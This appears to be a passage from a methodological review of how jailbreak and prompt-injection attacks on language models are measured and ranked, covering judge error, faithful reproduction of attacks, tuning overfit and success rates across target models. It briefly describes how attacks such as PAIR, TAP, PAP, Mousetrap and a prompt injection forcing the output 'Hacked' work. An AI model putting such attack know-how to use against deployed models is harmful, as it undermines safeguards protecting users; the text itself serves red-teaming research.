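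Researchers should also check judges separately at each level of difficulty. A vague or garbled answer to a demanding request is harder to judge correctly than a flat refusal, so an FPR averaged over all requests may be too low for some and too high for others. The studies described here mostly break errors down by attack, model or topic, and none appears to report them by measured difficulty.

Small validation samples leave a lot of uncertainty about a judge's error rates. For *DoubtProbe* (2026), which tests a defence against jailbreaks, three experts labelled 50 responses from each type of attack. If a judge wrongly accepted 5 of 50 failed responses, its estimated FPR would be 10%, but the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 21%. On a hard set, that uncertainty could exceed the difference between two attacks. If the true success rate were 5%, a random sample of 50 responses would also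 contain only two or three real successes, too few to estimate the TPR.

It is more efficient to sample the counted successes and the rejected responses separately, then weight the results by group size. On a hard set, there may be few enough counted successes for people to check them all, ideally without knowing which attack produced each response. In the first table, that would mean reading 14 responses per 100 requests and removing the nine or ten false successes. The judge would still have missed about one real success per 200 requests, and checking a sample of the rejected responses could help estimate that rate.

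## Whether a ranking of attacks carries over to other models and settings

Suppose attack A succeeds on more requests than attack B when both run on the same requests, with equal budgets and a sound judge. The usual conclusion is that A is the stronger attack, but it depends on four further premises:

- the requests represent the goals of interest;
- the experimenter implemented and tuned both attacks equally well;
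- A would also lead on other target models;
- strength is a single quantity, which the success rate measures.

If one of these is false, A still did better in the experiment, but it may not do better elsewhere.

### Different goals, different winners

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), first released in June 2026 and since revised, tested three Anthropic models against up to four families of attack. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and counted an attack as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

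On Opus 4.8, whether PAIR or TAP succeeded more often depended on the category of request. PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of cybersecurity requests and TAP on 11.4%. For criminal and economic requests, such as fraud, PAIR succeeded on 4.8% and TAP on 11.5%. The two attacks had different budgets, but each used the same settings in both categories. A developer worried about malware would therefore rank PAIR first, while a bank worried about fraud would rank TAP first. With the two categories weighted equally, the attacks would have almost the same success rate.

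By contrast, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, TAP beat PAP, which rewords the request once using a persuasion technique, in all ten categories, so TAP ranks higher for any mix of the ten. On Fable 5.1, PAP led in three categories, including criminal and economic requests (15.7% against 11.3%), so the overall ranking again depends on the mix.

### Whether the copy of a rival attack is faithful

Attack A may have beaten attack B because the experimenter implemented B poorly. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can matter, using a system of AI agents that turns jailbreak papers into working code. The system reproduced five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the developers' code as a reference. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. For GTA, which presents the request as part of a game-theory scenario, the code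 raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points.

One safeguard is to check that each copy of an attack reproduces its published result before comparing it with other attacks. Fang and colleagues did this for 30 attacks in work presented at ICML 2026. They used the dataset and target model from each original paper, and the original judge where feasible. On average, the copies' success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones.

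An average this close to zero is little evidence that any particular copy is accurate, because copies that score too high cancel out copies that score too low. The copy of the SATA-MLM attack scored 20 points above the published rate, and the copy of ISA scored 16 points below. The average gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. Sampling error could explain much of that, because if an attack's true success rate is 80%, its measured rate on 50 requests will be off by about 4.5 points on average. Sampling error is less likely to explain the largest gaps.

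Gaps of this size can change a ranking. Nine of the 30 attacks had published results on AdvBench against GPT-4, and six of the 36 possible pairs change order between the published and reproduced rates. For example, SCP led QueryAttack by 91.8% to 82.2% in the original papers but trailed it by 80.0% to 84.0% in the reproductions.

One-sided repairs also raised the average. If a copy fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, an AI agent tried once more to fix it, but copies that scored too high were not reviewed this way. Without the repairs, the average deviation would have been between one and two points below zero. Copies that score too high can be just as misleading. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's gain partly to stronger retries, so the copy may be a better attack than the original.

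Matching the published success rate is also weak evidence that a copy is faithful when that rate is near 100%, because quite different versions of an attack could all reach it. Fang and colleagues therefore compared four copies with the developers' code by hand. All four kept the main steps of the original, with small differences such as a fixed sampling temperature instead of a random one. This is better evidence than the success rate alone, but it covers only four of the 30.

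### Tuning that does not carry over

Even a faithful copy of an attack can perform worse than other attacks because its settings suit a different task. *Claudini* addressed this by tuning the published attacks before comparing them with those its AI agents had designed. It used the program Optuna to try 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 attacks, using five random strings on Qwen-2.5-7B.

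Part of the improvement applied only to those five strings. For the attack with the best default results, tuning reduced the average loss by 2.08 on the tuning strings but by only 1.57 on unseen ones, about a quarter less. The agents' methods could overfit too. GPT-5.5's best method without the copying shortcut beat the tuned attack by 0.64 on its development strings but by only 0.35 on unseen ones.

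An attack's settings can also overfit to a target model. The table shows average losses on unseen random strings. ADC is a published attack that starts from continuous mixtures of tokens and gradually turns them into actual text.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned on Qwen | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
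| ADC, default settings | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned on Qwen | 5.24 | 10.89 | 6.03 |
| Best method from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

With default settings, GCG and ADC have almost the same average loss. Tuning on Qwen improved both attacks on Qwen, but on the other models GCG improved on average while ADC became much worse. Claude's method has by far the lowest loss on Qwen and the lowest average loss, yet on Llama 2 it does worse than GCG with default settings.

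A second experiment in *Claudini* shows why the final comparison should use unseen targets. The target model was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and the agents developed their attacks on a single harmful request. On that request, three published attacks reached lower losses (0.01 to 0.03) than the two best methods from Claude (0.13 and 0.30). But on 40 unseen requests, Claude's methods succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 30% to 48% for the published attacks.

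The size of Claude's lead is less certain. Each of the two methods was the version with the highest success rate in a run of 100 attempts, measured on the same 40 requests. Choosing the best version on the test requests favours versions that did well by luck on those requests. A third set of requests, used only after the choice, would remove this bias.

The best remedy for unequal tuning is to give every attack the same tuning budget, development targets and development models. *Claudini* went further than most comparisons by tuning the published attacks, but it did not fully equalise the conditions, because Optuna tuned those attacks on Qwen alone, while Claude developed its methods on three models in turn.

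### From random strings to a hardened 70B model

*Claudini* also tested whether methods developed on random strings work on a more realistic task. The target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker added text to material the model should have treated as untrusted, and tried to make it output the word "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. Across 50 harmless instructions, the best methods from Claude and Kimi succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best tuned published attack.

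Unusually, the success rates alone are enough for a paired test here. The agents' methods never failed, so the two results can differ only on the nine instructions where the published attack failed. If both ran on the same 50 instructions, all nine differences favour the new method, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.004.

The result is good evidence that some of what the agents learned on random strings was general, because the new task had a different model, a meaningful target string and a defence that the agents had not encountered during development. A benchmark of random strings can therefore help researchers find better optimisers, even though forcing random strings is not itself a goal.

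The 50 instructions varied the context, but the target was always the same single word, so the test shows little about longer or less common strings. It also included no harmful requests. A model may refuse those in many ways, and a jailbreak has to produce a useful answer, so an optimiser that reliably forces one word could still be poor at jailbreaking.

The test also does not show that the random-string benchmark ranks attacks correctly in general. Showing that would require testing many methods, good and bad, on both tasks and comparing the two rankings. The copying shortcut is one exception, since it came first on random strings but not on this task. With Qwen, Kimi's and Claude's best methods were nearly tied on random strings, but against the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign, Kimi's succeeded on 92% of instructions and Claude's on 84%.

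### Rankings that change with the target model

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks and ran them on ten target models, using AdvBench and the same judge throughout. Each attack kept the budget from its original paper, so the results do not completely separate the effect of the method from that of its budget.

On average, attacks that refine a prompt using the target's responses had the highest success rate, at 60.3%. On GPT-4 they succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try random variants independently. The order reversed on GPT-5.1, where refinement succeeded 26.8% of the time and independent variants 50.9%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the best search strategy depends on the target model.

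The GPT-5.1 figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. Only five attacks used random variants, and two of them were versions of JAIL-CON, with success rates of 94% and 90%. The other three averaged about 24%, slightly below the average for attacks that use feedback. So the reversal may reflect JAIL-CON's strength on this model rather than a general advantage of random variants.

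The order of individual attacks does change between models, however. On GPT-5.1, the stronger version of JAIL-CON succeeded on 94% of requests. Mousetrap, which hides the request behind a series of decoding steps, could not have succeeded on more than about 71%, given the average for its group. On GPT-OSS-120B, Mousetrap succeeded on 82% and the stronger version of JAIL-CON on none.

An experimenter can limit the claim to the models tested or test a varied set of models. If attack A leads attack B on all ten of ten unrelated models, chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.002). A lead on eight of ten is much less convincing (p ≈ 0.11). Models from the same developer provide less evidence than this calculation assumes, because similar training may give them similar weaknesses.

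### Difficulty relative to the attacker

Many jailbreaks use one language model to attack another, so success also depends on which model the attacker uses. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the refusal training from 22 models so the models would agree to attack, and ran PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, which works towards the harmful request over several turns. Each attack had up to 25 attempts on each of 50 HarmBench requests.

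They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. If $a$ is the attacking model's score and $t$ the target's, their typical curve for the best of the four attacks is

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73\left[\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}\right] - 0.79.$$

This closely resembles the Rasch model, with capability scores in place of strength and difficulty. For an attacking model that scores 60%, the curve predicts a success rate of about 65% against a target that scores 40%, but only 8% against a target that scores 80%. An attacking model that scores 80% would succeed against the harder target about 31% of the time. The target's difficulty therefore depends on the attacker, and a model that seems almost unbreakable in one study may be only moderately hard to break in another.

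Capability is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to attack. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their capability scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that safety training was the reason, and they left these models out when calculating the typical curve. But the curve for Qwen2.5 models predicted results on closed reasoning models fairly well.

A more capable attacking model should do better against every target, so the curve alone does not imply that rankings change. But if a new method uses a stronger attacking model than its rival, its lead may come from the model rather than the method. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. When all four methods had the same attacking models and query budget, PAIR and TAP did better overall, although Crescendo and PAP did better on more robust targets.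 Using the same attacking model removes one source of bias, but the ranking can still depend on the target.

### Small success rates on current models

On recent models, low success rates can make differences between attacks hard to detect. The table gives Franco's results for TAP and PAP, each run on all 7,826 requests.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
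| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP's lead in points | 5.5 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| TAP's successes per PAP success | 2.8 | 11.9 | 1.1 |

TAP leads on all three models, so the order carries over, but the size of its lead varies between models. The lead is largest on Opus 4.8 when measured in percentage points and on Fable 5 when measured as a ratio.

These comparisons are possible only because the number of requests is large. With 50 requests, TAP would average 2.5 successes on Fable 5, and PAP would usually have none.

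TAP's lead was smaller on Fable 5.1, but the attacking model changed along with the target. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model attacked Fable 5.1. The new attacker might therefore explain the smaller lead, which Franco attributes to Fable 5.1 being unusually vulnerable to persuasion. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help TAP and PAP by roughly the same amount. The evidence from Panfilov and colleagues does not support this, because success rose more steeply with capability for some methods than for others. PAP might benefit more from an attacker that writes better prompts, since it has no search to make up for a weak first prompt. As Franco notes, attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question.

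An attack can also have a low success rate because the model often returns nothing. Fable 5 gave a non-empty response to only 56% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among TAP attempts that got a response, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from declining to answer. The advantage is still real, because declining to answer is a way of resisting the attack. The two models also answered different prompts, so the success rates among answered attempts don't compare them on the same targets.

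### Average success and unique success

Even if a ranking held for every goal and every model, "stronger" could still mean two different things. In an invented example, existing attacks can already break 90 of 100 requests, and no attack has yet broken the other 10.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on 90 requests that earlier attacks can break | 72 | 45 |
| Successes on 10 requests that no earlier attack has broken | 0 | 5 |
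| ASR | 72% | 50% |
| Unique successes | 0 | 5 |

A unique success is a request that one attack breaks and no other attack in the comparison does. Attack A is much better for someone who can use only one attack, but attack B is more valuable to someone who already has the earlier attacks, because A adds nothing to them. B also matters more to a developer who believed that the last 10 requests were safe.

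A model can have a low average attack success rate and still be very vulnerable to particular attacks. Fang and colleagues tested 30 attacks on GPT-OSS-120B. Half never succeeded, and the average success rate was only 9%, but Mousetrap succeeded on 82% of requests and RTS, which presents the request as part of a crime report, succeeded on 51%. At least 31% of the requests therefore failed with RTS but succeeded with Mousetrap. A developer who tested only typical attacks would have badly underestimated the risk.

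A weakness of unique success as a measure is that it depends on which other attacks are in the comparison. If a researcher added a near-copy of B that broke the same five requests, both would have zero unique successes, although B would be as useful as before. Counting the requests that only these two attacks break would avoid this problem.

Luck also matters more on the hardest requests. Suppose ten equally strong attacks each have a 2% chance of breaking a request. If each attack is run once, there is about a 17% chance that exactly one succeeds, which would look like a unique ability. Among 100 such requests, about 17 would be broken by only one attack, purely by chance. Running all ten attacks again on those requests would show whether the same attack keeps succeeding.
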